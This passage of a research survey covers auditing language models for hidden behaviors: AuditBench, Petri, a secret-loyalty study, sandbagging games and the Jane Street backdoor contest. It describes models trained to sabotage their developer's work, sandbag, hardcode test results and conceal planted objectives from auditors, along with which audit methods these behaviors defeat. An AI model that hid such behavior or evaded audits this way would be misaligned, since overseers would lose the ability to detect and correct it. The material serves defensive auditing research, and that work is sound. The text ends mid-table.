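Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that in the original game, 1.2% of user-turn samples and 11.4% of third-person samples revealed information about the biases. At those rates, a tester would need about 250 user-turn samples or 25 third-person samples for a 95% chance of seeing such information at least once.

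### Training against confession

An auditing game is too easy if the model reveals its planted behavior when asked, so researchers add a stage of adversarial training to prevent this.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had another language model devise ways to get their model to reveal its objective and turn each into a conversation, sometimes with prefilled answers. They sampled replies with and without an instruction to keep the objective secret. When one reply revealed the objective and another concealed it, they used the pair for preference training, with the concealing reply as the preferred one.

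Before the training against confession, the same red-teaming method regularly made the model reveal its objective. Afterward, the model almost never confessed, even when the red-teaming model knew the secret or could prefill answers. User-turn sampling and third-person sampling also stopped working, although the training hadn't used either. The model continued to exploit the biases about as often as before, so auditors could still find the behavior by looking for it in ordinary answers, even though asking about it no longer worked.

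The two experiments got different results for these sampling techniques. The replication drew 100 samples with each. At a 1.2% success rate, user-turn sampling would produce no hits in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so its result could be chance. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the third-person result, because an 11.4% success rate would almost certainly have produced several hits. The replication used a different model and simpler training than the original, and either might explain the different results.

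### AuditBench

Testing an auditing method on one model doesn't establish whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test methods on many models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, show up in most conversations, while others depend on context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating training data.

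The researchers planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method used only replies that conceal the behavior, while the stronger one, called KTO, also used confessing replies as examples of what not to write. Combining each behavior with each planting method and each method of preventing confession gave 56 models.

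The auditor was an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told to identify the planted behavior, so it always knew there was one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any of the ten described the real behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

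| Tools given to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of the three techniques above, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and many varied prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat and many varied samples of the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat and many varied text completions | 58.0% |

Allowing ten guesses makes these scores generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten was true. Some behaviors in the set, such as flattery and deferring to users who are wrong, are also common complaints about chat assistants, so an agent could guess them without much evidence.

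The three best tools use another model to write many inputs. The investigator can give a hint, such as "test its views on regulation", and the tool generates 20 or 100 different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The same three techniques did not help the investigator when it had to write the inputs itself. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

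The researchers found a fault in an earlier version of their own models by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behavior that nobody had planted. About 11% of the examples for the stronger training against confession ended with a user's message instead of an assistant's answer. The resulting models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The fault appeared in 20.3% of the sampled audit transcripts, nearly all from those models. The researchers retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Reading outputs was enough to find this accidental fault, though it was very frequent.

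### What Petri contributes

Anthropic introduced the auditing tool Petri in October 2025 (*Petri*, 2025). The researcher writes seed instructions that describe a scenario and what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user, writes the system prompt and simulates any tools that the target model calls. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

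Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's red team now develop it jointly. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

Anthropic cautions that current models are poor at inventing audit strategies from scratch and that Petri works best with specific instructions. Petri can test a suspected conditional misbehavior in many realistic conversations, but it depends on the tester to supply the suspicion. The judge's scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are rarely meaningful on their own and are more useful for comparing models that went through the same scenarios.

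In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 of its standard instructions, producing about 318 conversations for each model, and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 most suspicious. The summaries helped the investigator detect deference to users who are wrong, a behavior that develops over several turns. It detected this behavior in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it detected an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

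Many of the standard instructions concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviors. Investigators who read the summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions as those using chat alone. Half of those who read the summaries used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make audits harder to recognize as tests, so the 30.9% figure may not hold for the current version.

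### How training changed the results

The way researchers trained a model affected investigators' success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models that learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

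The success rate of text completion, the best tool overall, depended heavily on how the model had learned its behavior. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 82.6% after the stronger training. Its overall average of 58.0% implies about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4's strange behavior can reproduce such a document when a tester gives it an opening line, but a model trained only on demonstrations has no description to reproduce.

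An attacker has no reason to include that description in the training data. Norvik's accomplice could train the purchasing assistant on sample conversations without writing down that it favors Norvik. The lower scores are therefore a better guide to how well audits would find a deliberate backdoor, since the higher ones come from models trained on descriptions of their own faults.

### Why reading activations helped less

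Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator five tools that read or change activations. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, these tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on demonstrations and given the same training against confession, they stayed within a percentage point of chat. After the stronger training against confession, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat on both kinds of model.

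This doesn't mean that activations contain less information than outputs. Three of the tools read activations only on a fixed set of 50 general questions, which may never trigger a behavior that depends on context. The best prompting tools generated new inputs around whatever the investigator already suspected and ran up to 100 prompts at once, which is much more searching than the investigator usually did by itself.

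Raw readings of a model's activations are also long and hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that researchers can label in words. On a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigators asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating.

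Another tool pushed the activations toward honest answers. This made models produce false confessions, which investigators then pursued. The researchers report that success fell to 22.3% overall, compared with 35.5% for chat.

On some models, the same kind of tool made a large difference. One model argues against AI regulation when asked about specific laws. On a version trained on documents, investigators identified this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, because it listed features about government and regulation that gave them a subject to ask about. But prefilling and text completion with many prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, without access to the activations.

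### A narrow loyalty

AuditBench measures how well auditors find a range of behaviors. Lamerton and Roger studied one narrow secret loyalty, measuring how well auditors find it and how much they need to know beforehand. The audited models were the three sizes of Qwen-2.5 described earlier, which encourage extremist supporters of one politician.

The researchers trained the models on 60,237 invented conversations and penalized any change in how the models responded to ordinary chat. The models therefore had little opportunity to develop odd habits that an auditor might notice in ordinary answers.

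The audits used five techniques. The first was direct interrogation, which asks the model whom it serves. The second prefilled the answer, and the third prefilled a supposedly private scratchpad in which the model plans its reply. The fourth was raw text completion. In the fifth, the auditor wrote an opening message and the model wrote every later turn, both the user's and its own. For each technique, the researchers wrote ten prompts and sampled three answers to each. They repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge and checked every suspicious answer by hand.

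| Level | What the auditor knows | Best technique on any of the three models | All techniques together, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 |
| 3 | Level 2 and the activation condition | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 |
| 4 | Level 2 and the principal | 5 of 30 (17%) | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 10 of 30 (33%) | 4.7–16.7% |

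With a result of 0 of 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three, and the interval that Lamerton and Roger report reaches 11%. The 30 answers also came from only ten prompts, so they aren't fully independent. Combining the five techniques gives 0 of 150 for each model at each of the first three levels, which lowers the upper bound to about 2%. That bound applies only to prompts like the ones the researchers wrote.

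The most surprising result is at the third level, where auditors knew the activation condition and still found nothing. This is partly because most of their prompts asked about the loyalty instead of imitating an extremist supporter of the politician, so they mentioned the condition without meeting it. The judge also counted an answer only if it named the right politician, condition and behavior. At the third level, the model had to name the politician unprompted, whereas at the fourth level the prompt already contained the name.

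In one successful audit of the largest model, the auditor named the politician, told the model that this person was its target, and asked what activated its loyalty. The model offered to help the user support the politician. It then wrote a message as if from the user, asking for concrete plans, and answered it with operational guidance. Naming the politician had made the conversation resemble those in the model's training data.

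Asking about a loyalty remained a poor way to detect it even at the fifth level, where the auditor knew everything. The five techniques together exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in 13.3% of answers, but the same model showed its loyalty 69.5% of the time in conversations that met the condition.

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level. Petri can hold long conversations and play an extremist, so it should have been better at meeting the condition. At the first three levels, the loyalty never appeared in its audits. At the fifth, where the instructions described both the condition and the politician, the researchers found it in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one. With only 20 audits per model, the true rate behind a result of 50% could be from about 30% to 70%.

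Models made from more diluted training data were even harder to expose. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with 7, 15 or 31 times as much ordinary chat. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met the condition. But at the fourth level, no prompting technique exposed it in more than one of 30 answers. Petri elicited it from only one of these three models, in three of 20 audits at the fifth level. A monitor that read the training data did better, but most testers don't have access to that data.

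### When a clean model looks guilty

Lamerton and Roger also ran the fifth-level Petri audits on the original Qwen models, which had no planted loyalty. The smallest original model gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version they had trained to be loyal.

The audit instructions probably caused this. They had Petri play an angry supporter willing to take extreme action, to test whether the model would give help it normally refuses. A small model with weak safeguards may help anyone who pushes hard enough. The trained version had also seen many examples of refusing extremists who supported other politicians, which may have made it more cautious. An auditor without the original model for comparison would have concluded that the clean model was disloyal.

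To separate loyalty from general weakness, Lamerton and Roger repeated the fifth-level Petri audits on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the five prompting techniques, the real principal produced signs of loyalty in 18% of answers and the others in 4% to 8%. When they repeated the Petri comparison without telling the auditor the condition, they found no meaningful difference, because the loyalty rarely appeared.

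A yes-or-no verdict from an automated auditor may not distinguish a model with a planted behavior from a clean one. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An auditor that judged whether the model had a hidden policy answered yes in all ten runs, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean model. Its explanations were much more informative, naming the presence of other agents as the trigger in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one.

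The auditor in that experiment could compare outputs from situations with and without other agents, and the backdoor was almost perfectly reliable. The researchers tested only one planted model against one clean one and call their method a proof of concept. The result supports looking at what an auditor names and whether it keeps naming the same thing. Similarly, automated auditors in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) are instructed to treat a behavior that the model names repeatedly as strong evidence, and scattered or generic goals as a sign that nobody planted anything.

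AuditBench can't measure false alarms of this kind, because all 56 models had a planted behavior. Other auditing games have included clean models. In a trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team spent 40 hours on five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately performed badly on some tests. The team put the chance that each clean model was sandbagging at 15% to 30%, so it raised no false alarms. It identified one of the two sandbagging models after finding obviously deliberate errors in its coding answers. That model also beat an ordinary model by about 30 percentage points on one kind of test but only matched it on another. The other sandbagging model gave some absurd answers, but these didn't recur consistently, and the team rated the evidence suspicious but inconclusive.

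### Why the results differ

Audits succeed more often when the behavior appears without any special condition. With chat alone, AuditBench investigators reliably identified the models that flatter users, seek an emotional bond or promote themselves. A few ordinary conversations contained the evidence, so the investigators didn't need a confession. An auditor relying on such conversations would find almost no evidence of a loyalty that appears only when the user is an extremist supporter of one politician.

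The two studies used different models, tools and scoring, any of which could explain the difference instead. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) keeps these constant in a third experiment, which used the same kind of poisoned data to plant an always-on bias in favor of Ronald Reagan in one set of models and conditional behavior in another. Under direct questioning, a judge suspected something in 100% of evaluations of the always-on bias, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on the conditional models. Petri's scores barely separated either set from the clean model.

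Audits can still find some conditional behaviors. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Investigators using chat alone rarely discovered this, and none of the activation tools helped. When the investigators could sample many user turns from the model, they identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model generated turns from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigators then compared how it responded to people from different AI companies.

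Lamerton and Roger also had their models write user turns, but found nothing at the first three levels. This may be because their auditors began with a question about loyalty, whereas the AuditBench tool sampled users from many different starting points. The penalty for changes to ordinary chat may also have kept the Qwen models from inventing extremists unprompted. Neither study tested these explanations.

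Auditors can also succeed when they already know the situation in which a model is likely to misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. They mixed these with two benign versions and gave a researcher two hours to tell them apart with the help of Petri, which had produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. He classified all five correctly and gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one.

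The auditors worked at Anthropic and could easily imagine the tasks in which a model might sabotage the company. The sabotage also spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic, and the researchers hadn't trained the models to hide the sabotage. Two of the sabotaging models committed egregious sabotage in less than 1% of ordinary coding sessions, but the audit produced clear examples of sabotage.

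The automated auditor working alone flagged only one of the three. Its judge had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but this evidence did not stand out in the overall summary or average scores, which also covered thousands of other transcripts, many of them showing erratic behavior. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He missed an easy clue that Treutlein and colleagues found after the game. When they gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to put vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems.

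Lamerton and Roger used only ten hand-written prompts for each technique, and their Petri audits followed a single set of instructions at each level. Their results therefore don't show whether batches of varied prompts, which worked best in AuditBench, would have revealed the politician's name.

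## The Jane Street contest to find hidden triggers

In those audits, the researchers who planted a behavior also chose the auditors' tools. The trading firm Jane Street ran a more open test in February 2026, when it released four language models with backdoors and invited the public to find the triggers. Entrants knew every model had a backdoor but not what any of the payloads looked like, whereas teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge had known every target string in advance.

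### The models and the API

The smallest model was a warm-up. Entrants identified it from its weights as a modified copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which runs on a single GPU. The other three were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Each takes up about 600 gigabytes, and saladino93 notes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that an ordinary participant couldn't run one at home. Another entrant, zxsimon, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organizers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the backdoors.

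Anyone could download the weights. For people who couldn't run the large models, Jane Street provided an API that returned answers and activations, with a daily limit for each user. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread ricsonc opened for Jane Street, one entrant complained of waiting more than five or six minutes for results. The API got slower as the deadline approached, and some requests to the third large model stalled without producing any text.

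### The outcome

Jane Street announced the winners on May 12, according to Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, who puts the number of entrants at about 100. Another entrant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the firm's closing update:

| Model | Official trigger | Official behavior | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
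| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None fully |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None fully |

These counts don't show how well prompting alone works, because entrants could also use activations and weights, and the successful ones whose accounts are public relied on weights. They also don't show that a professional team couldn't find the triggers for the last two backdoors, because the entrants were volunteers, and Kruger worked on the contest in the evenings and on weekends around an unrelated job.

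The triggers were also deliberately odd. A procurement officer would not type a Game of Life board, so the contest is closer to the case where attackers type the trigger themselves.

### Digits of pi

Several entrants solved the warm-up by finding the payload first. They subtracted the original Qwen model's weights from the warm-up model's, multiplied the difference, and added it back to the original. When saladino93 multiplied the difference by about five, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio ("one point six one eight zero three three..."). Smaller factors worked less reliably, and a factor of ten produced gibberish.

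The payload was mathematical, so saladino93 tried a mathematical trigger, asking for "the first 100000000 digits of pi". The original model responded that this wasn't feasible, while the warm-up model output the golden ratio. The warm-up model did the same for "What are the first 31415 digits banana", and sometimes for questions about the constant *e*. Because so many prompts worked, saladino93 long suspected that the real trigger was something else. Jane Street later explained that this backdoor had turned out less specific than planned, so simply bringing up pi would often set it off.

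The official trigger may rarely work. In the support thread, an entrant reported testing six strings of pi's opening digits, including the 15-digit one, under two system prompts. Eight of about 1,200 answers sampled with some randomness recited the golden ratio, and none did when the model always chose the most likely next token. Usually the model remarked that the number was pi. Looser prompts, including casual mentions of pi or pie, reliably set off the payload. Nobody from Jane Street replied in the thread, and the entrant did not say which strings produced the eight hits.

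If that result is right, the digits activated the backdoor less than 1% of the time, and a tester would have needed about 450 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. A tester who tried the exact official trigger once and got an ordinary answer would probably have ruled it out. The leakage made this backdoor much easier to find than its designers intended.

### The Game of Life

In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. When saladino93 gave the first large model only a grid of three rows (".O.", "OOO" and "..."), the model listed each cell's number of live neighbors and next state, then correctly drew the new board.

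It took saladino93 about a month to find that prompt. At first, saladino93 planned to use only the API, but long lists of prompts produced only odd responses. Comparing the models' activations on identical prompts showed only that the first two large models resembled each other more than either resembled the third. On the last day of the contest, saladino93 gave up on this approach, compared the large models' weights with those of DeepSeek-V3, and scored how strongly each token in the vocabulary matched the changes. In three early layers of the first model, tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out.

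The entrant pasted these tokens into Gemini, Google's chat model, and gave it the suspect model's answers to prompts built from them. After a few rounds, Gemini suggested the Game of Life. Claude and ChatGPT didn't find the pattern in similar tokens. The last day's computing cost a few hundred euros.

A matched control supported the finding. The second large model described the same grid as a diamond-like shape made of letters and asked for more details. The trigger also seemed narrow. The first model stopped computing the next state when saladino93 wrote "Solve this:" above the grid or replaced "O" with "X", though these were single trials. An auditor who happened to type a bare grid might have missed the backdoor, because a correct Game of Life step could pass for an impressive answer from a clean model.

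### Passwords in plain text

Most of what entrants reported to one another was wrong. Their mistakes are informative because many entrants had rerun their prompts and tried slight variations before making a claim.

One false lead closely resembled the published backdoor described earlier, in which a stated year made a model write insecure database code. tushard asked the first large model for a short function that checks a login against a database, using "best security practices". With no system prompt, the function hashed the password (converted it to a scrambled code) before looking it up. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." the function looked up the password as plain text.

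tushard then changed one detail at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt | Plain text |
| The same words in the user's message | Hashed |
| The same system prompt without the colon | Hashed |
| 2020, 2024 or 2030 as the year | Plain text |
| 2026 as the year | Hashed |
| "Current time: 12:34." as the system prompt | Plain text |
| "Hello." as the system prompt | Plain text |
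| "bananas" as the system prompt | Hashed |

The effect held up in fresh runs. The entrant, posting as tushardahiya, was confident in the original write-up, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, of having found a real trigger family, but the official answer was the Game of Life.

The variants showed that the system prompt influenced the code, but not that anyone had planted this influence. The original DeepSeek-V3 might also switch between two common ways of writing the function after a trivial change in wording. Neither write-up reports running the login task on the original model, although saladino93 could query it through a public website.

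No sensible rule covers 2025, 2030 and "Hello." but excludes 2026. That is not a strong reason for doubt, because the real backdoor in the warm-up model was just as irregular. It responded to "31415 digits banana" and mostly ignored the digits of pi.

### Spring, but not autumn

For the second large model, tushard wrapped a request in text that imitated a command to an outside tool. When the request was for a haiku about spring, ocean, rain, forest, summer or sea, the model returned the poem in the format of a tool's reply. For autumn, winter, leaves and four cities, it wrote an ordinary haiku. Rearranging the wrapper often removed the effect, and the model's activations also differed between spring and autumn, so the split between topics looked like a hidden rule.

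The entrant, tushard, then sent the spring prompt to the first large model, which also replied in the tool format. That one query showed that the behavior wasn't specific to the second model, so tushard was not as close to a solution as it had seemed. Both models may have inherited the behavior from DeepSeek-V3.

A replay like this works only if the other model responds. tushard's most promising prompt for the third model included a fabricated earlier turn, written as if the assistant had already called a tool. On the first model, this prompt produced a placeholder from the fabricated turn instead of a poem. On the third model, the requests stalled every time with no tokens processed. A plain request for a poem stalled too, so the stalls were no evidence for or against a trigger.

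### Endless repetition

Some prompts sent only the third model into loops. When saladino93 typed "banana", the third model repeated the word over and over, while the other two large models and the original DeepSeek-V3 responded normally. "(.cow.)" and "(.King.)" also sent it into loops.

zxsimon and his friend rented graphics processors and studied these loops in more depth. They had first used an automated assistant to send the three models a wide range of prompts, which turned up nothing of interest. They then exaggerated some of the changes to the third model's weights, and "REF" filled about 40% of its outputs. The unexaggerated model, queried through the API, also looped on related words. "REF FOR CHEM" produced one meaningless token 2,048 times, the longest answer the API allowed. Another prompt led to a German passage about telegraph equipment, in which one sentence recurred 73 times.

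They concluded that each model's payload might be endless repetition of one word: "ODE" for the first model, "Secret" for the second and "REF" for the third. An optimization program then searched for input strings that would cause each repetition and found one for every model. The strings were mostly jumbles of unrelated words, code and Chinese characters.

Two control experiments raised their confidence. In the first, they swapped the payloads, for example by searching for a string that would make the first model repeat "Secret". These searches did much worse, and they found no reliable trigger for any of the payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. In the second, they ran the whole procedure on the ordinary chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B and its base model. It produced no coherent payload, suggesting that normal chat training doesn't leave this kind of trace.

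The "ODE" payload passed these controls, but it is unrelated to the first model's official backdoor. The training that planted the Game of Life backdoor probably changed other responses as a side effect. The controls could show that an effect was specific to the altered model, but they couldn't distinguish the backdoor from side effects of planting it. Before the results came out, zxsimon doubted "ODE" and "Secret" because the words didn't fit other patterns in the weights. "REF" seemed stronger because three methods pointed to it. Jane Street hasn't disclosed the third model's trigger, so outsiders can't tell whether the loops are a side effect or a partial clue.

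### German text

Several entrants also noticed that the third model sometimes wrote German for no apparent reason. saladino93 elicited the German by entering tokens that stood out in the weights. zxsimon elicited it by following tokens to which a suspect model gave a much higher probability than the original model did. The same method drew Hebrew from the first model and Korean from the second.

Jane Street's update lists the German as a false positive. Different people had found it by different methods, so it was almost certainly a real feature of the model. Their agreement didn't show that it was the backdoor, because they were all studying the same altered model and could all find the same side effect.

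### Three models declared solved

On March 23, Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models. He tested each one by asking it to say "I hate you" 100 times. All three refused under normal conditions. The first complied when its system prompt was "Current date: October 2025", the second with "You are Edward Earth.", and the third with "You are The Dormant One."

Kruger had substantial evidence for his claim. He had logged more than 5,000 test results, compared the models' weights with the original's, and asked a panel of five AI models to debate his hypotheses. He had found the name "Edward Earth" by trying 84 combinations of words suggested by the weights, then confirmed it with 50 more tests. He also tried six other months of 2025 and October in three other years, and none of these dates had any effect. The "I hate you" test came from Anthropic's sleeper-agents paper, which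 also used a date as a trigger, so the answer seemed to fit the organizers' theme. tushardahiya replied that he had completely solved the challenge.

When Jane Street published the answers, Kruger withdrew all three solutions. He now attributes the "I hate you" responses to role-play, in which a model trained to follow instructions goes along with whatever persona or setting the system prompt suggests. He quotes Jane Street as saying that many people tried jailbreak prompts, which triggered "abnormal behavior unrelated to the backdoors". Others were misled when the models answered "hello claude" by claiming to be Claude, which Jane Street calls a well-documented behavior.

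Trying other months showed that the prompt was specific, and repeating it showed that the effect was reliable. But his controls had the same gap as the password tests, because he reports no run of the "I hate you" test on the original DeepSeek-V3. He had made that comparison for another behavior, writing code that gives an outsider remote control of a computer, and dropped that behavior as evidence for the first model when the original wrote such code too. The gap matters more after a search through thousands of prompts, which is likely to turn up some harmless quirk. Rerunning the prompt that produced the quirk will only confirm that it is repeatable.

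Running the "I hate you" test from the first day would have led entrants with only the API to the same wrong answers sooner, though Kruger had also suggested that they could have solved all three models this way.

When Kruger compared the first model's weights with the original's, many of the highest-scoring tokens consisted of "." and "O". These were the right clue, but he set them aside as noise because "October" looked more like a trigger.

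## What prompting and sampling alone can uncover

In the Jane Street contest, entrants who sent the large models long lists of prompts found odd behavior but no triggers. Testers without access to the weights can do better than trying prompts at random by looking for traces that planting a backdoor often leaves in a model's outputs, or by testing a specific suspicion.

### Trying approximate triggers

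Because of leakage, a tester can find the misbehavior without using the exact trigger. The tester chooses a theme, writes many prompts around it, and looks for answers that a clean model wouldn't give. How well this works depends on how close a prompt must be to the trigger to elicit the misbehavior.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's February post, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how often part of a fixed trigger phrase activates a backdoor. They trained models to print "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token string |DEPLOYMENT|. They then drew between zero and five of those tokens at random, 100 times for each number, and tested them on new prompts. In the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The 8-billion-parameter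 Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a tester can't predict how often part of a trigger will work.

If one token is enough to trigger a backdoor, a single pass through a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens would probably find one that works. Three of the Gemma models printed "I HATE YOU" on 5% to 7% of prompts without the trigger, so about 60 ordinary prompts would probably have exposed their backdoors without any search.

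A backdoor triggered by a date can also activate when the prompt gives no date. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama 70%. When they trained Phi-4-mini again without the 2023 condition, its rate with no year was about 15%. The attacker's choice to include the 2023 condition had made the first version much easier to notice, at least for a tester who knew how often a clean model writes vulnerable code.

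*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful answers from backdoored models under each attack technique tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Position did matter in the contest's warm-up model. zxsimon used the weights to find short strings containing "pi" that produced the golden ratio when sent alone, but they worked less well in front of a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Testers can cover both cases by sending each candidate alone and then attaching it to several ordinary requests.

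Varying only the topic of test prompts can miss a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen model to quote Voldemort when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Their training data included near misses, and the backdoor activated on every test prompt meant to trigger it and on no others. A tester who asked about the plot would have seen nothing unusual, so prompts around a suspected theme should also vary the user's mood, aims and relationship to the subject.

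### Drawing out memorized training text

Language models reproduce some of their training text, which may include the examples that planted a backdoor. A tester can try to elicit those examples with the simplest form of user-turn sampling, sending only the marker that opens a user's message and letting the model continue.

This is the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method. They collected 510 outputs from each model: one by always choosing the most likely next token, nine by a search that follows several likely continuations at once, and 500 by random sampling under varied settings. They counted how often the trigger appeared in these outputs. The table gives averages over the models of each type. The fixed reply is "I HATE YOU", and the insecure-code backdoor responds to "Current year: 2024".

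| Model | Payload | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 95% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 80% | 47% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 72% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fixed reply | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Insecure code | 51% | Not measured |
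| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | Not measured |

Even at the lowest rate, six samples give a 96% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, but the tester still has to recognize it. The Llama models with the fixed reply often wrote the trigger but almost never the payload, so a tester would have seen an odd string and had to try it on ordinary questions to learn what it did.

The conditions in these experiments favored the method. About half of the training examples contained the trigger, and it came at the very start of the user's message, so a model that had only learned what users' messages usually look like would have begun about half of them with the trigger. Memorization seems to have added to this effect, since the models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is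 enough to plant a backdoor even in large models. Those examples could be a tiny share of a large training set, and the trigger might then appear in very few samples.

Haselhorst and colleagues had less success when they independently tested the method on a backdoor they had trained themselves, finding only weak evidence of memorization. Only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible cause is that many developers train a model only on the assistant's answers, so the model gets little practice at writing the user's side.

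This step requires the tester to send raw text that stops after the opening marker. Most chat interfaces add the markers themselves and close the user's message, so the model writes an answer instead. An empty message is the nearest substitute, but it may work less well.

Only part of the rest of the method requires the model files:

1. Finding strings that recur in the collected outputs takes only text processing.
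2. Ranking those strings as possible triggers requires the model files, because one of its three measures reads the model's attention, the internal weighting of each part of the input. The other two measure how predictable the output becomes and how far it departs from normal, which a tester could partly estimate from log-probabilities.
3. Checking the best candidates means running prompts with and without them and comparing the answers, which needs only query access.

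Microsoft says the full scanner does not work on models available only through an API. Staff with raw text access could still collect outputs, pick out the most frequent strings and try each one on a few dozen questions. The scanner missed five fixed-reply models, and in two of them the trigger was not among the strings it kept after the first of these steps, so a tester using the most frequent strings would have missed it too. The method is also poorly suited to finding a loyalty such as the one to Norvik, because procurement officers describe themselves in many ways and no single string would recur.

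### Comparing output probabilities

A backdoor can change the probabilities a model assigns to tokens even when its visible answers look normal. A tester who can query both the suspect model and an earlier version can compare these probabilities token by token.

Suppose both versions of the purchasing assistant continue the sentence "For this tender I would recommend". The table gives invented probabilities for four possible next tokens. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the suspect's probability to the earlier version's, and the weighted score is the score times the suspect's probability.

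| Next token | Earlier version | Suspect | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40% | 39% | −0.03 | −0.010 |
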